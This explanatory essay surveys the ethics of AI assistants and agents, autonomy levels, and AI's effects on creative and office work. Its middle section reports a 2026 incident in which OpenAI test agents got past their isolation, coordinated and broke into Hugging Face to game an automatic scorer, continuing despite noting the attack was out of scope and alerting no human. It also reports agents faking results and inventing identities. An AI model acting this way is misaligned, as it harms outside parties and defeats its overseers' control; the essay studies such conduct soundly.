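The patients who compete with the man may have no assistant, or a worse one. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish between people who have no access to a good assistant, people who have a slower or less reliable version, and people who have access only to a system that harms them. They cite a study of voice assistants in which speakers of African American Vernacular English changed how they spoke so the device would understand them. Such users own the technology but get less from it and have to do extra work.

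They also imagined a future in which patients can book hospital appointments only through an AI assistant. A person who distrusts the assistant would have to give up the appointment to avoid using it. They pointed to existing systems that work this way, such as an official phone app at the US border. Migrants who did not use the app faced a higher bar for claiming asylum.

Gabriel and colleagues want developers to design assistants together with marginalized communities, because handing out assistants would not be enough. One Laptop per Child, a program to supply cheap computers to poorer countries, largely failed because it did not fit the places that received the computers. But even if everyone had an excellent assistant, a clinic would have no more appointments to offer.

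### When everyone has an assistant

If every patient's assistant checks the page every second, none of them gains an advantage and the clinic's website has to handle the traffic. Each assistant could do better for its user by reserving three appointments and cancelling two later, which would leave fewer for everyone. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by defecting while the others cooperate. Making each assistant more faithful to its user would not help, because every assistant is already doing what its user wants. Ticket-buying software already works like this, buying seats in bulk for resale at a profit.

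In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) asked readers to imagine millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf. The paper considers how such interactions could go wrong. If two friends' assistants are choosing a restaurant, the one that commits first can leave the other with no choice but to agree. The same problem would be more serious if two politicians' assistants were dividing a public budget. Interacting software can also fail quickly. On May 6, 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value in fifteen minutes, and many experts blamed automated trading programs that kept selling in response to one another. An automatic pause in trading broke the cycle, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

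Gabriel and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for assistants, and continuous monitoring of the assistants' effects on society, including on people who don't use them. Where a rule such as a ban on holding several appointments can solve the problem, it has to apply to every company, or the one that ignores it will attract customers. Assistants could also make cooperation easier. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants could pool information to reduce traffic jams. By the same logic, they could arrange for patients who can wait to swap appointments with patients who can't.

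### Grading agents

An assistant that only lists free appointments needs less oversight than one that books and pays for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a way to describe such differences. They grade an agent on four dimensions:

- autonomy: how far it can act without outside direction or control
- efficacy: how much it can affect the world around it
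- goal complexity: how complicated the goals are that it can pursue
- generality: how wide a range of tasks and domains it can handle

For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at the lowest level can act only as the person in charge dictates. A system's grades on all four dimensions make up its "agentic profile". They draw up profiles for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with access to tools. Comparing these systems helps to explain why they use four dimensions. AlphaGo and the car both choose their own moves, but only the car can physically injure someone. The car does one job, while a language model with tools can do many.

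A profile is meant to guide how much oversight an agent gets, and what kind. A system that follows a fixed workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need rigorous safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that applying the same rules to both would create "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". But a profile describes one agent at a time. A simple program that only checks a clinic's page would score low on generality and goal complexity, yet ten thousand copies of it could still shut other patients out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize that interacting agents raise problems of their own, so a regulator would need to know how many agents are in use as well as how each one scores.

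Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) took the subject to a wider scientific audience with *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a comment published in the journal Nature in August 2025. They say that capable agents raise new questions about safety, relationships between people and machines, and social coordination. They also give the economic case for agents, citing a McKinsey forecast that generative AI could bring in $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are in wide use. They insist that people need to know who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

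### Agents that users control

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, regard conflicts of interest, such as a commission from a clinic, as the likely result of who builds the agents. The three researchers, based at Princeton, the Hebrew University and the Australian National University, start with the companies that already stand between people and what they want online, such as Amazon for shopping and Google for search. They describe these platforms as self-serving intermediaries that set the terms on which others can deal with one another. eBay, for instance, detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details.

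They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", controlled by such companies or by AI companies that hope to replace them. Platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars in AI investments to recover, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Kapoor and colleagues argue that platform agents would make four existing problems worse:

- Surveillance: targeted advertising works on statistical patterns and seldom sways any one person, but an agent could know its user as well as a close friend does.
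- Market power: an Airbnb guest can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, while someone whose agent does all the booking has fewer chances to look around. An agent with years of memories about its user would also be hard to replace.
- Attention: an agent that reads the web for its user chooses both what the user sees and how to present it.
- Rule-making: a company can build its own rules into the agent and so prevent users from doing things it dislikes.

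Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is the "agent advocate", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and act only in the user's interests. It could fetch posts or products from a platform without exposing the user to tracking and advertisements. Buyers and sellers could each have an advocate, though they would still need a service to match them. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting different systems, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

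An agent advocate would protect the man with the mole from the paid referral, but not the other patients from him. Because it acts only for him, it has no reason of its own to stop checking the clinic's page every second, which is the excessive loyalty that Gabriel and colleagues warn against. If it runs on his own computer, there may also be no deployer with logs of what it did. The safety standards that Kapoor and colleagues propose could limit both problems, but only by making the agent accountable to someone besides its user.

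### Who wrote the standard, and who applies it?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* has 57 authors, and all but five list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, all units of Google, which stands to profit from assistants. Gabriel told TIME that the paper was among the first steps in Google's effort to anticipate how agents might change the world. TIME reported that the paper would influence the design of Google's systems, but it is hard for outsiders to check such influence.

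The paper warns that developers may steer users toward paying partners, make them dependent on a product or ignore harms to society, and it calls for outside regulation because a company's own promises are not enough. It is weaker on whether anyone should build such assistants. It raises the question of what "ought" to be built, but most of its recommendations concern how to build assistants well. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that a paper written mainly by experts is likely to have blind spots, and they encourage research that involves the people affected. That would change how the research is done, but their employer would still have an interest in how the question of what to build is answered.

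Another objection is that Gabriel and colleagues wrote about products that did not yet exist. They call their approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics" and argue that by the time the effects are certain, it will probably be too late to change them. They were soon proved right about the basic capability. About a year later, Kapoor and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released agents that use a web browser, though they described the agents' performance as limited. Gabriel and colleagues' predictions about society had weaker support, largely analogies with ticket bots, trading programs and companies' automated customer service. However, their account of the four parties does not require assistants to be very capable, since an assistant that books the wrong clinic harms its user even if it could never negotiate a budget.

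The hardest objection is that the account does not specify who settles a conflict between the parties. It forbids "disproportionate" favor but leaves the definition of "disproportionate" to public principles. Gabriel and colleagues anticipate the question "Who gave you the right to decide?" and suggest several ways to earn that right, including public deliberation and asking representative samples of people which values an assistant should follow. They also hold that some claims, such as a right to privacy, should never be traded against benefits to other people. But they concede that developers often set the rules used in training through private decisions that outsiders cannot see.

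Until a public body takes over that task, the developer decides, even though it is one of the four parties. The guardrail that stops the man's assistant from inventing symptoms is the kind of mechanism Kapoor and colleagues fear, because a company can just as easily use it to stop him from booking with a competitor.

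## Should fully autonomous agents be built, and what did the break-ins of 2026 show?

Most work on assistants assumes that companies will build them. In 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) holds that the risk to people increases as users give up more control to an agent. Its lead author, Margaret Mitchell, also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Ethics scholars, safety researchers and journalists then disagreed about whether the agents or OpenAI had failed.

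### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues write about an agent's "autonomy" and avoid crediting it with "agency". Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons, and nobody has established that AI systems have these. Autonomy comes in five levels, depending on how much of a program's course the model decides. The researchers adapted the levels from a Hugging Face blog post that introduced software for building agents. For a shop that uses a language model to handle complaints, the levels might look like this:

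| Level | What the model could do with a complaint | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Summarize it for the staff | Everything the program does |
| Router | Send it to the refund procedure or the repair procedure | What each procedure does |
| Tool call | Fill in the refund form, including the amount | What kinds of task the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Look up the order, pay the refund, email the customer and judge when to stop | Which functions exist |
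| Fully autonomous agent | Write and run a new program to settle the matter | Nothing, because the system is in control |

At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can keep it from contacting outsiders by blocking the function that does this. At the fifth and last level, the model can write that function itself.

How much a ban would cover depends on how full autonomy is defined. The researchers' table classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. A ban based on that definition would abolish a large and popular class of products. Their introduction, however, describes systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent that stays within a fixed set of permissions. A ban on those systems would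 mainly require developers to set limits that agents cannot get around.

### From rising risk to a prohibition

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research papers, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. They then considered how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy increases. For nine values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they list only growing risks. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), benefits may grow as well.

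"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that factual errors become riskier as systems gain autonomy. When a model only produces text, a person can check it and correct a mistake, but a multi-step agent may base its next five actions on the same mistake. The paper also warns that steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and that an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail. It acknowledges that agents could also help people, for example by guiding a blind person through a busy staircase or finishing routine paperwork so that the user has more time for family.

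Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. But their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit at the fifth level, so they must mean either that this benefit is too small to justify the risk or that people can get most of it from semi-autonomous agents. Either could be true, but the comparison only lists the benefits people hope for and the harms they fear, without estimating how likely or how large they are.

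Rising risk can't justify the prohibition by itself, because risk also rises from the first level to the second, and the researchers don't want to ban routers. The better argument is that full autonomy removes a person's ability to say no. The researchers recall a night in 1980 when American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it applies less to a program that sorts photographs.

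One reply is that autonomy is a design choice that developers should match to the setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profiles support this view because they grade what an agent can affect separately from how independently it acts. An agent that writes its own code on a disconnected computer, using invented data, may endanger nobody. An agent that only calls a tool to fill in the dose on a hospital prescription could kill someone. A rule based on level of autonomy alone would forbid the first agent and allow the second.

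The reply assumes that the setting stays as the designer arranged it. But an agent that can write new code may find a way out of the disconnected computer, and it would then be operating outside the setting that justified its autonomy. In early 2025 this was mostly a theoretical worry. Mitchell and colleagues also considered the claim that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and might help with climate change and hunger. They answered that people should still keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it.

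### An agent that can read everything

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, objects to how much personal data agents need, which the five levels don't measure. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and would probably send much of this data to a company's servers for processing. Encryption protects a message travelling between two phones, but it does little good if another program on one of the phones can read the message and pass it on.

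Her objection applies even to an agent that asks permission before every step, because it has to read the calendar and the messages before it can suggest anything. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in their discussion of privacy. An agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. They expect this danger to grow with autonomy. It probably does, but people can also give a lot of data to an agent that has little autonomy.

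If the agent ran on the user's own device, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, the company might never see the data. The agent would still have access to nearly everything, including messages from friends who never agreed to this, and so would anyone who hijacked it.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies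 AI safety.

Many agents had tasks that they could not complete as intended. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. By the time of the attack, agents already had a way to obtain the answers improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that improper answers would pass. The effort was wasted because, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company's scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

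Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, a situation that traceability proposals are meant to prevent. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

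Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had reached outside networks during internal evaluations, apparently on a smaller scale. Another group of researchers found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had left on an obscure German wiki, starting in May. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an agent in one of its tests had invented human identities to deceive real people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A faked result is much less serious than a break-in, so the total is a better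 measure of how widespread the behavior is than of how dangerous it is.

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their inquiry did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, semi-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation" because they had relied so heavily on AI to read the records.

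### Dangerous agents or a careless company?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the break-in a wake-up call. He said that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive for goals nobody intended, as controlled tests had already shown. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, replied on LinkedIn that calling the agent reckless is a category error, because software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reported both positions in July.

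Dignum argued that the two descriptions lead to different remedies. People who say that the model "wants" or "chooses" something tend to look to technical alignment research, while those who focus on the institution ask for compulsory tests before release, duties to report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm. She warned that companies which present such incidents as unavoidable shift responsibility "from a controllable business decision to an uncontrollable technical fatality". Current law gives her some cause for concern, since California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents but NPR found that OpenAI's incident did not meet the threshold.

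Much of the evidence for her reading comes from OpenAI's own account. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this behavior was, and the evaluations resumed. No alarm led OpenAI to the agents until July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that the training, whose incentives the company had set, had then reinforced it, even if the company did not intend this.

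The container's failure doesn't prove that OpenAI was negligent, since the task may have been harder than anyone knew. Judging negligence requires some idea of what a careful company would have done. AI systems were already known to cheat, and OpenAI's own report illustrates this with the decade-old case of the boat-racing program. Within weeks of the break-in, the company was working on stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, much of which it could probably have done before. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who studies such systems for a living, said that the scale of the agents' cooperation surprised her.

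OpenAI lost control of its agents, but Anthropic, Meta and a government safety institute had trouble too, so one company's carelessness doesn't explain all the incidents. Either containing capable agents is hard, or the whole industry does it badly, as companies in a race have reasons to do. The public record gives little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Bengio's reading better explains what happened once the agents were in contact. No person told them to cooperate or to attack another company. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the permitted scope, and continued anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. NPR reported that at most six considered alerting a human, and that none did. A lapse in supervision explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they behaved this way. Describing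 only the agents' behavior, though, leaves out who gave them impossible tasks, who weakened the safeguards, and who restarted the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument fits both sets of facts. It applies whenever people have handed over control, even if the agent has no will of its own, and it implies that developers are responsible for what they build. They had written that an agent might override its guardrails, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did.

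Mitchell and colleagues' prohibition would have been less useful than their warning. OpenAI designed limits for its agents, but the agents got past them during the test and so became fully autonomous under the narrower definition. A rule about what to build could have prevented this only if the builder knew in advance whether the limits would hold. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents can't override their constraints, and after July this looks like the most important and hardest part of their proposal. The incident also weakens the opposing view that autonomy should be matched to the setting, because OpenAI had chosen a setting to suit risky agents and the agents changed it. Such matching makes sense only if someone has tested the limits against an agent at least as capable as the one they must contain.

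Rob Reich, a political scientist who helps direct Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, also combined the two concerns. At a panel there some weeks after the attack, reported by Infobae, he said that the deliberate deception disturbed him most and that there was genuine reason to worry. He compared letting developers evaluate their own systems to asking students to grade their own exams, and wanted governments or other outsiders to evaluate them instead. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking Washington to support tools for slowing AI development. Reich said he might not take the signers seriously if they hadn't thought of stopping work for a day.

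### The argument over "rogue"

Headlines usually described the agents as having "gone rogue", which many critics considered wrong in a way that benefits the companies. Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who has written a history of people refusing machines, told NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) on September 13 that the company itself had created the conditions for an agent to go rogue. He was also wary of people inside the laboratories talking about extinction, because it makes the product sound immensely powerful to investors. The Associated Press advised journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", as Anika Collier Navaroli noted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026).

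Calling an agent autonomous can serve as an excuse, as an episode from before the July break-in shows. After a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected an AI agent's contribution to a programming library, the agent published an article attacking him. Its owner later told him anonymously that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist's article in Truthdig, calls this "responsibility laundering". It is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine.

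Some critics went further than the evidence allows. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argued that such agents are still under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged them and stopped paying attention. But it is hard to say that OpenAI controlled the agents when it discovered their attack on another company a week later. In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins made a similar claim in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), writing that the agents had been poorly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server, rather than "cheating" or "hacking". They were poorly restricted, but OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and from one another, and they got past both restrictions and entered another company's systems without permission. This is usually called hacking when a person does it, and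 using the word for a program doesn't imply that the program has feelings.

Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. She writes that the child had not attained superintelligence but had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". The comparison is a good corrective to the headlines, but it also likens the agents to a motivated person, which shows how hard it is to avoid human terms for systems that pursue goals. Avoiding them completely would make the events harder to describe, since "the agents shared information" is clearer than any account in terms of probabilities.

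Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes nearly the opposite view. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he suggests treating independent agents as something like a new species, because many may come to act with nobody able to control or answer for them. This description doesn't fit the agents of July, which ran on OpenAI's systems for OpenAI's purposes, though it may become reasonable for agents that run on scattered computers with no known owner.

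"Rogue" therefore both describes behavior and assigns blame. The description is accurate, because the agents did things nobody had told them to do, but the word also wrongly implies that the company was a bystander. Glyn Moody separated the two in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calling the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism while still finding the events worrying.

### "AI risk deniers"

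In mid-September, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* accused a surprisingly large group of progressive critics of shrugging off the break-ins as marketing. The magazine was itself on the left, wanted aggressive regulation and thought the companies incompetent. It granted that the marketing theory made some sense, because AI executives' dark warnings had not stopped investors from funding them. But it pointed out that the public had not been won over. In a Pew survey, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

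The order of events is a bigger problem for the marketing theory. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first company to report the break-in, and it did not yet know whose agents had done it. Outside researchers found the messages on the German wiki. A company may exploit such news once it is out, but that has no bearing on whether the events took place.

The Nation's evidence is weaker for the scholars it names. It quotes Emily Bender's remark that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", but she posted that about predictions of an AI takeover in 2023, three years before the break-ins, so it doesn't show how she responded to the attack on Hugging Face. When somebody on X asked Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the incident, which The Nation itself calls overly anthropomorphized, she answered that she had not spent decades in research to talk about "the Cookie Monster not being real". She mocked the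 account and declined to discuss it, but did not deny that the break-in happened.

The label fits Dignum even less, since her whole argument is that a company must answer for what its agents did, which depends on the agents having carried out the break-in.

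## What did labor-centered scholars say when AI reached creative and office work?

Dignum argued that people should examine a company's decisions as well as its software. Scholars who study work had examined employers in much the same way since 2022, when image generators and then chatbots began to produce things that people had been paid to make. This can harm workers through displacement, which is losing work to a machine, or degradation, which is keeping the work but with worse pay, terms or content. Public debate was mostly about displacement, while labor-centered scholars wrote more about degradation, which can happen even if the machine is not very good.

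### What artists objected to

Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion learn from huge collections of captioned pictures copied from the web, and can imitate a living artist's style on request. Jiang, Brown and colleagues reviewed the consequences in "AI Art and its Impact on Artists", a 2023 AIES conference paper. Its authors included working artists as well as Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR.

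Labor-centered scholars reported that artists lost income when clients used a generator instead of hiring them. Imitations could also damage artists' reputations, because artists had no say over what the imitations depicted. Companies had trained their models on artists' work without asking, which raised questions of consent, copyright and plagiarism. These complaints are connected because the portfolios that illustrators post online to attract clients are also used to train generators that compete for those clients.

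Jiang and colleagues also argued that a generator is not an artist, because it has no experience to express. This resembles the argument about meaning in *Stochastic Parrots* and has a similar limit, since a publisher that needs a cheap book cover may not care whether anybody meant anything by it. The complaints about income and consent don't depend on whether a generator is an artist.

The paper recommended laws that force companies to disclose their training data, and tools that help artists keep their work out of it. Meanwhile, artists and writers were demanding consent, credit and compensation, and the Authors Guild asked AI companies for all three in an open letter. Consent lets artists refuse to have their work used for training, while compensation pays them for that use, once or at intervals, and may come to far less than the commissions they lose to a generator.

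*Glaze* (2023) introduced one such tool, which protects artists from models that copy their style. Its developers also surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. Almost all respondents (97%) expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, with 78% expecting it to affect their own and 94% expecting it to affect that of newer artists. These were the expectations of an unusually attentive group, 91% of whom had read extensively about AI art, but their worry about newcomers was consistent with later evidence from payroll records.

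A later survey of about 360 visual artists, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), found strongly negative feelings about AI's effect on their careers. Some were optimistic because they expected customers to keep valuing human work or trusted their own ability to adapt. One art director said that only the chief executive and the staff just below him seemed to like the technology. Although 38% of the artists worked in an industry with organized labor, only 12% belonged to a union, so few could bargain collectively.

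### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. Its new agreement with the studios, which ran from September 25, 2023, to May 1, 2026, regulated how studios could use AI. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reprinted the Guild's summary of the terms, which did not ban AI despite the article's title.

The central rule is that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for what writers are paid and credited for. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that without this rule, a studio could generate a bad screenplay with AI, hand it to a writer and pay only the fee for a rewrite. Under the agreement, the studio has to treat that person as the first writer.

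The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives to a writer and cannot force a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT, according to Written By, the Guild's magazine. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023) notes that writers may choose to use AI if the company consents.

These terms protect writers whether the AI's output is good or bad. A writer who repairs a poor generated script gets the full fee, and a studio can't use a good one to reduce a writer's credit. But the AI terms protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires, and don't require it to hire any particular number. They also left the dispute over consent to AI training unsettled. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that the Guild kept the ability to challenge the use of its members' existing work to train AI.

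Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the deal would be a model for other industries that create content. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* reports similar protections against AI in several online media contracts, and Ananny and Karr's *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* examines how journalists' unions used bargaining to shape the use of AI in newsrooms. Freelance copywriters have no such contract, and researchers noted that the practice the screenwriters had prevented soon became common in copywriting.

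### How claims about AI change office jobs

Data & Society published two studies of a New York City law that requires annual bias audits of the AI tools employers use in hiring, and the work won a best-paper award at FAccT in 2024. According to its *Beyond the Hype*, the institute has since shifted its attention to how AI affects workers themselves.

One product of that shift is *Generative AI and Labor*, a primer by Nguyen and Mateescu (2024). They drew on journalism, academic studies and union documents rather than a survey of their own. They found that AI rarely replaces a worker outright. It usually takes over some tasks and leaves a person to do the others, and the employer then decides how much the remaining work is worth.

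Employers often decide that a worker's contribution is worth less once AI is involved. Companies hired copywriters to make clumsy AI text sound human, and paid them less than before for similar work on the grounds that they now contributed less. Some staff journalists took on editing and proofreading that freelancers had done. One journalist compared AI to a supermarket self-checkout, where the customer does the cashier's work.

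Employers can also split up a job. If AI does part of it, a manager may decide the position no longer justifies a full-time salary, keep the more valuable tasks for permanent staff, and contract out the rest. Platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr make this easy by offering freelancers from around the world. Nguyen and Mateescu cite an investigation in which freelancers in Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines described falling rates and fewer commissions.

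The third change is in monitoring, and call centers are the clearest example. Software can analyze a conversation in real time and show the worker what to say or how to sound. It can also summarize and score the call for a manager. Recordings of good calls can then be used to train a chatbot that may replace the workers who handled them. Customer service workers had been under digital surveillance for years, but older systems mostly measured things like call length. Language models can be used to assess what a worker said, and those assessments are difficult to dispute.

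In each case the employer makes the decision, although AI may get the blame. After years of financial decline, Arena Group, then the publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, announced AI-written articles and another round of job cuts at the same time. Health companies promoted computer-generated nurses at $9 an hour as an answer to a nursing shortage. National Nurses United, a union, replied that the country had plenty of licensed nurses and that hospitals were understaffing to save money.

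Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) give a more political account in *Artificial Power*, a report from AI Now. They think it matters less whether ChatGPT is useful than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They argue that the benefits of AI go to companies, and call the belief that they go to workers or the public "the productivity myth". They also predict that AI agents will make workplaces more bureaucratic and give workers less autonomy.

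That phrase claims both that AI does not make people much more productive and that workers don't share in the gains. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. Brennan and colleagues themselves say that software engineers, under pressure from employers, use Microsoft's Copilot to produce more code faster, and object that this undercuts the engineers' skills. Some programmers may see it differently. In a study by GitHub, programmers valued Copilot for taking over repetitive work, though the study deserves some caution because GitHub sells the product.

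Emily Bender and Alex Hanna put the argument most bluntly in *The AI Con* (2025), where they say AI is unlikely to replace most people's jobs but will make many of them worse. This fits Bender's earlier view that language models only produce plausible text. If that is true, somebody still has to check the text, and an employer who believes the sales pitch will underpay that person.

### The people behind the systems

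AI companies also create badly paid work. Data workers label images, rate chatbot answers and sort violent or abusive text so a model can learn to avoid it. OpenAI used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. In May 2024, Kenyan data workers wrote to President Biden that American companies were breaking local labor law and undermining workers' attempts to organize.

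The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli with support from DAIR, asked data workers to describe their own workplaces. Nguyen and Mateescu report that 16 people on four continents contributed and that their accounts were similar. Recurring problems in the industry include low or stolen wages and insecure jobs. Sixteen accounts can't show how common these conditions are. But workers who investigate their own industry know what to ask, and companies can't hide their findings as easily as those of people bound by confidentiality agreements.

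Sometimes people also do the work that customers think a machine is doing, a practice the writer Astra Taylor calls "fauxtomation". Laura Preston, also a writer, took over for a real estate chatbot named Brenda when it could not manage a conversation, and had to write like the bot so that customers wouldn't notice. Amazon's "cashierless" shops reportedly relied on nearly 1,000 workers in India to review most purchases, though Amazon disputed this.

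Hidden labor of this kind is evidence that a product does less than its maker claims, but the labeling used to train a model is not. People may have spent thousands of hours teaching ChatGPT which answers to prefer, but nobody is typing its replies. A company can train a very capable model with the help of mistreated workers, so the scholars' objection to how data workers are treated doesn't depend on doubts about what the models can do.

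### Can a system that does not work replace anyone?

Many of the scholars who say AI threatens people's livelihoods have also said that it does not work. The two claims seem to conflict, since a system that can't do a job shouldn't be able to replace the person doing it.

Brennan and colleagues argue that AI's harms follow "whether or not the technology even works well", because they depend on what those in power do with it. In 2023, for example, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, laid off its helpline staff shortly after they voted to unionize, and turned to a chatbot. The staff had already lost their jobs by the time the association had to suspend the bot for advising people with eating disorders to lose weight.

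Failures like this are visible, and employers sometimes reverse them. McDonald's dropped the drive-through chatbots it had tested with IBM after poor results. A decision not to hire is much harder to check. In late 2024 the head of a large software company said it would hire no software engineers in 2025, citing AI. If he overestimated the technology, no public failure would reveal the mistake, and the engineers the company didn't hire would work elsewhere or not at all.

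Over time, however, employers who have been misled about AI should learn from the results and start hiring again, while systems that really do the work should displace more people as they improve. This is only a rough test of whether the systems can do the work, because companies may take years to learn, and they copy one another. Companies can also take years to reorganize around a technology that works, so a small early effect may still be real.

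Brennan and colleagues stated in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon". Their claim was about profit, and AI companies may still lose money because they spend heavily. But customers have since paid far more for AI than the claim suggests. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year. Some customers may be wasting their money, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were.

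### What the employment figures show

AI affected freelance work early, because clients can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study by Demirci and others that compared types of work on online platforms. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Comparing types of work helps rule out a general slump in freelancing as the cause, but not a separate decline in demand for writers and programmers. Because the study counts posts, it doesn't show whether the remaining jobs paid less.

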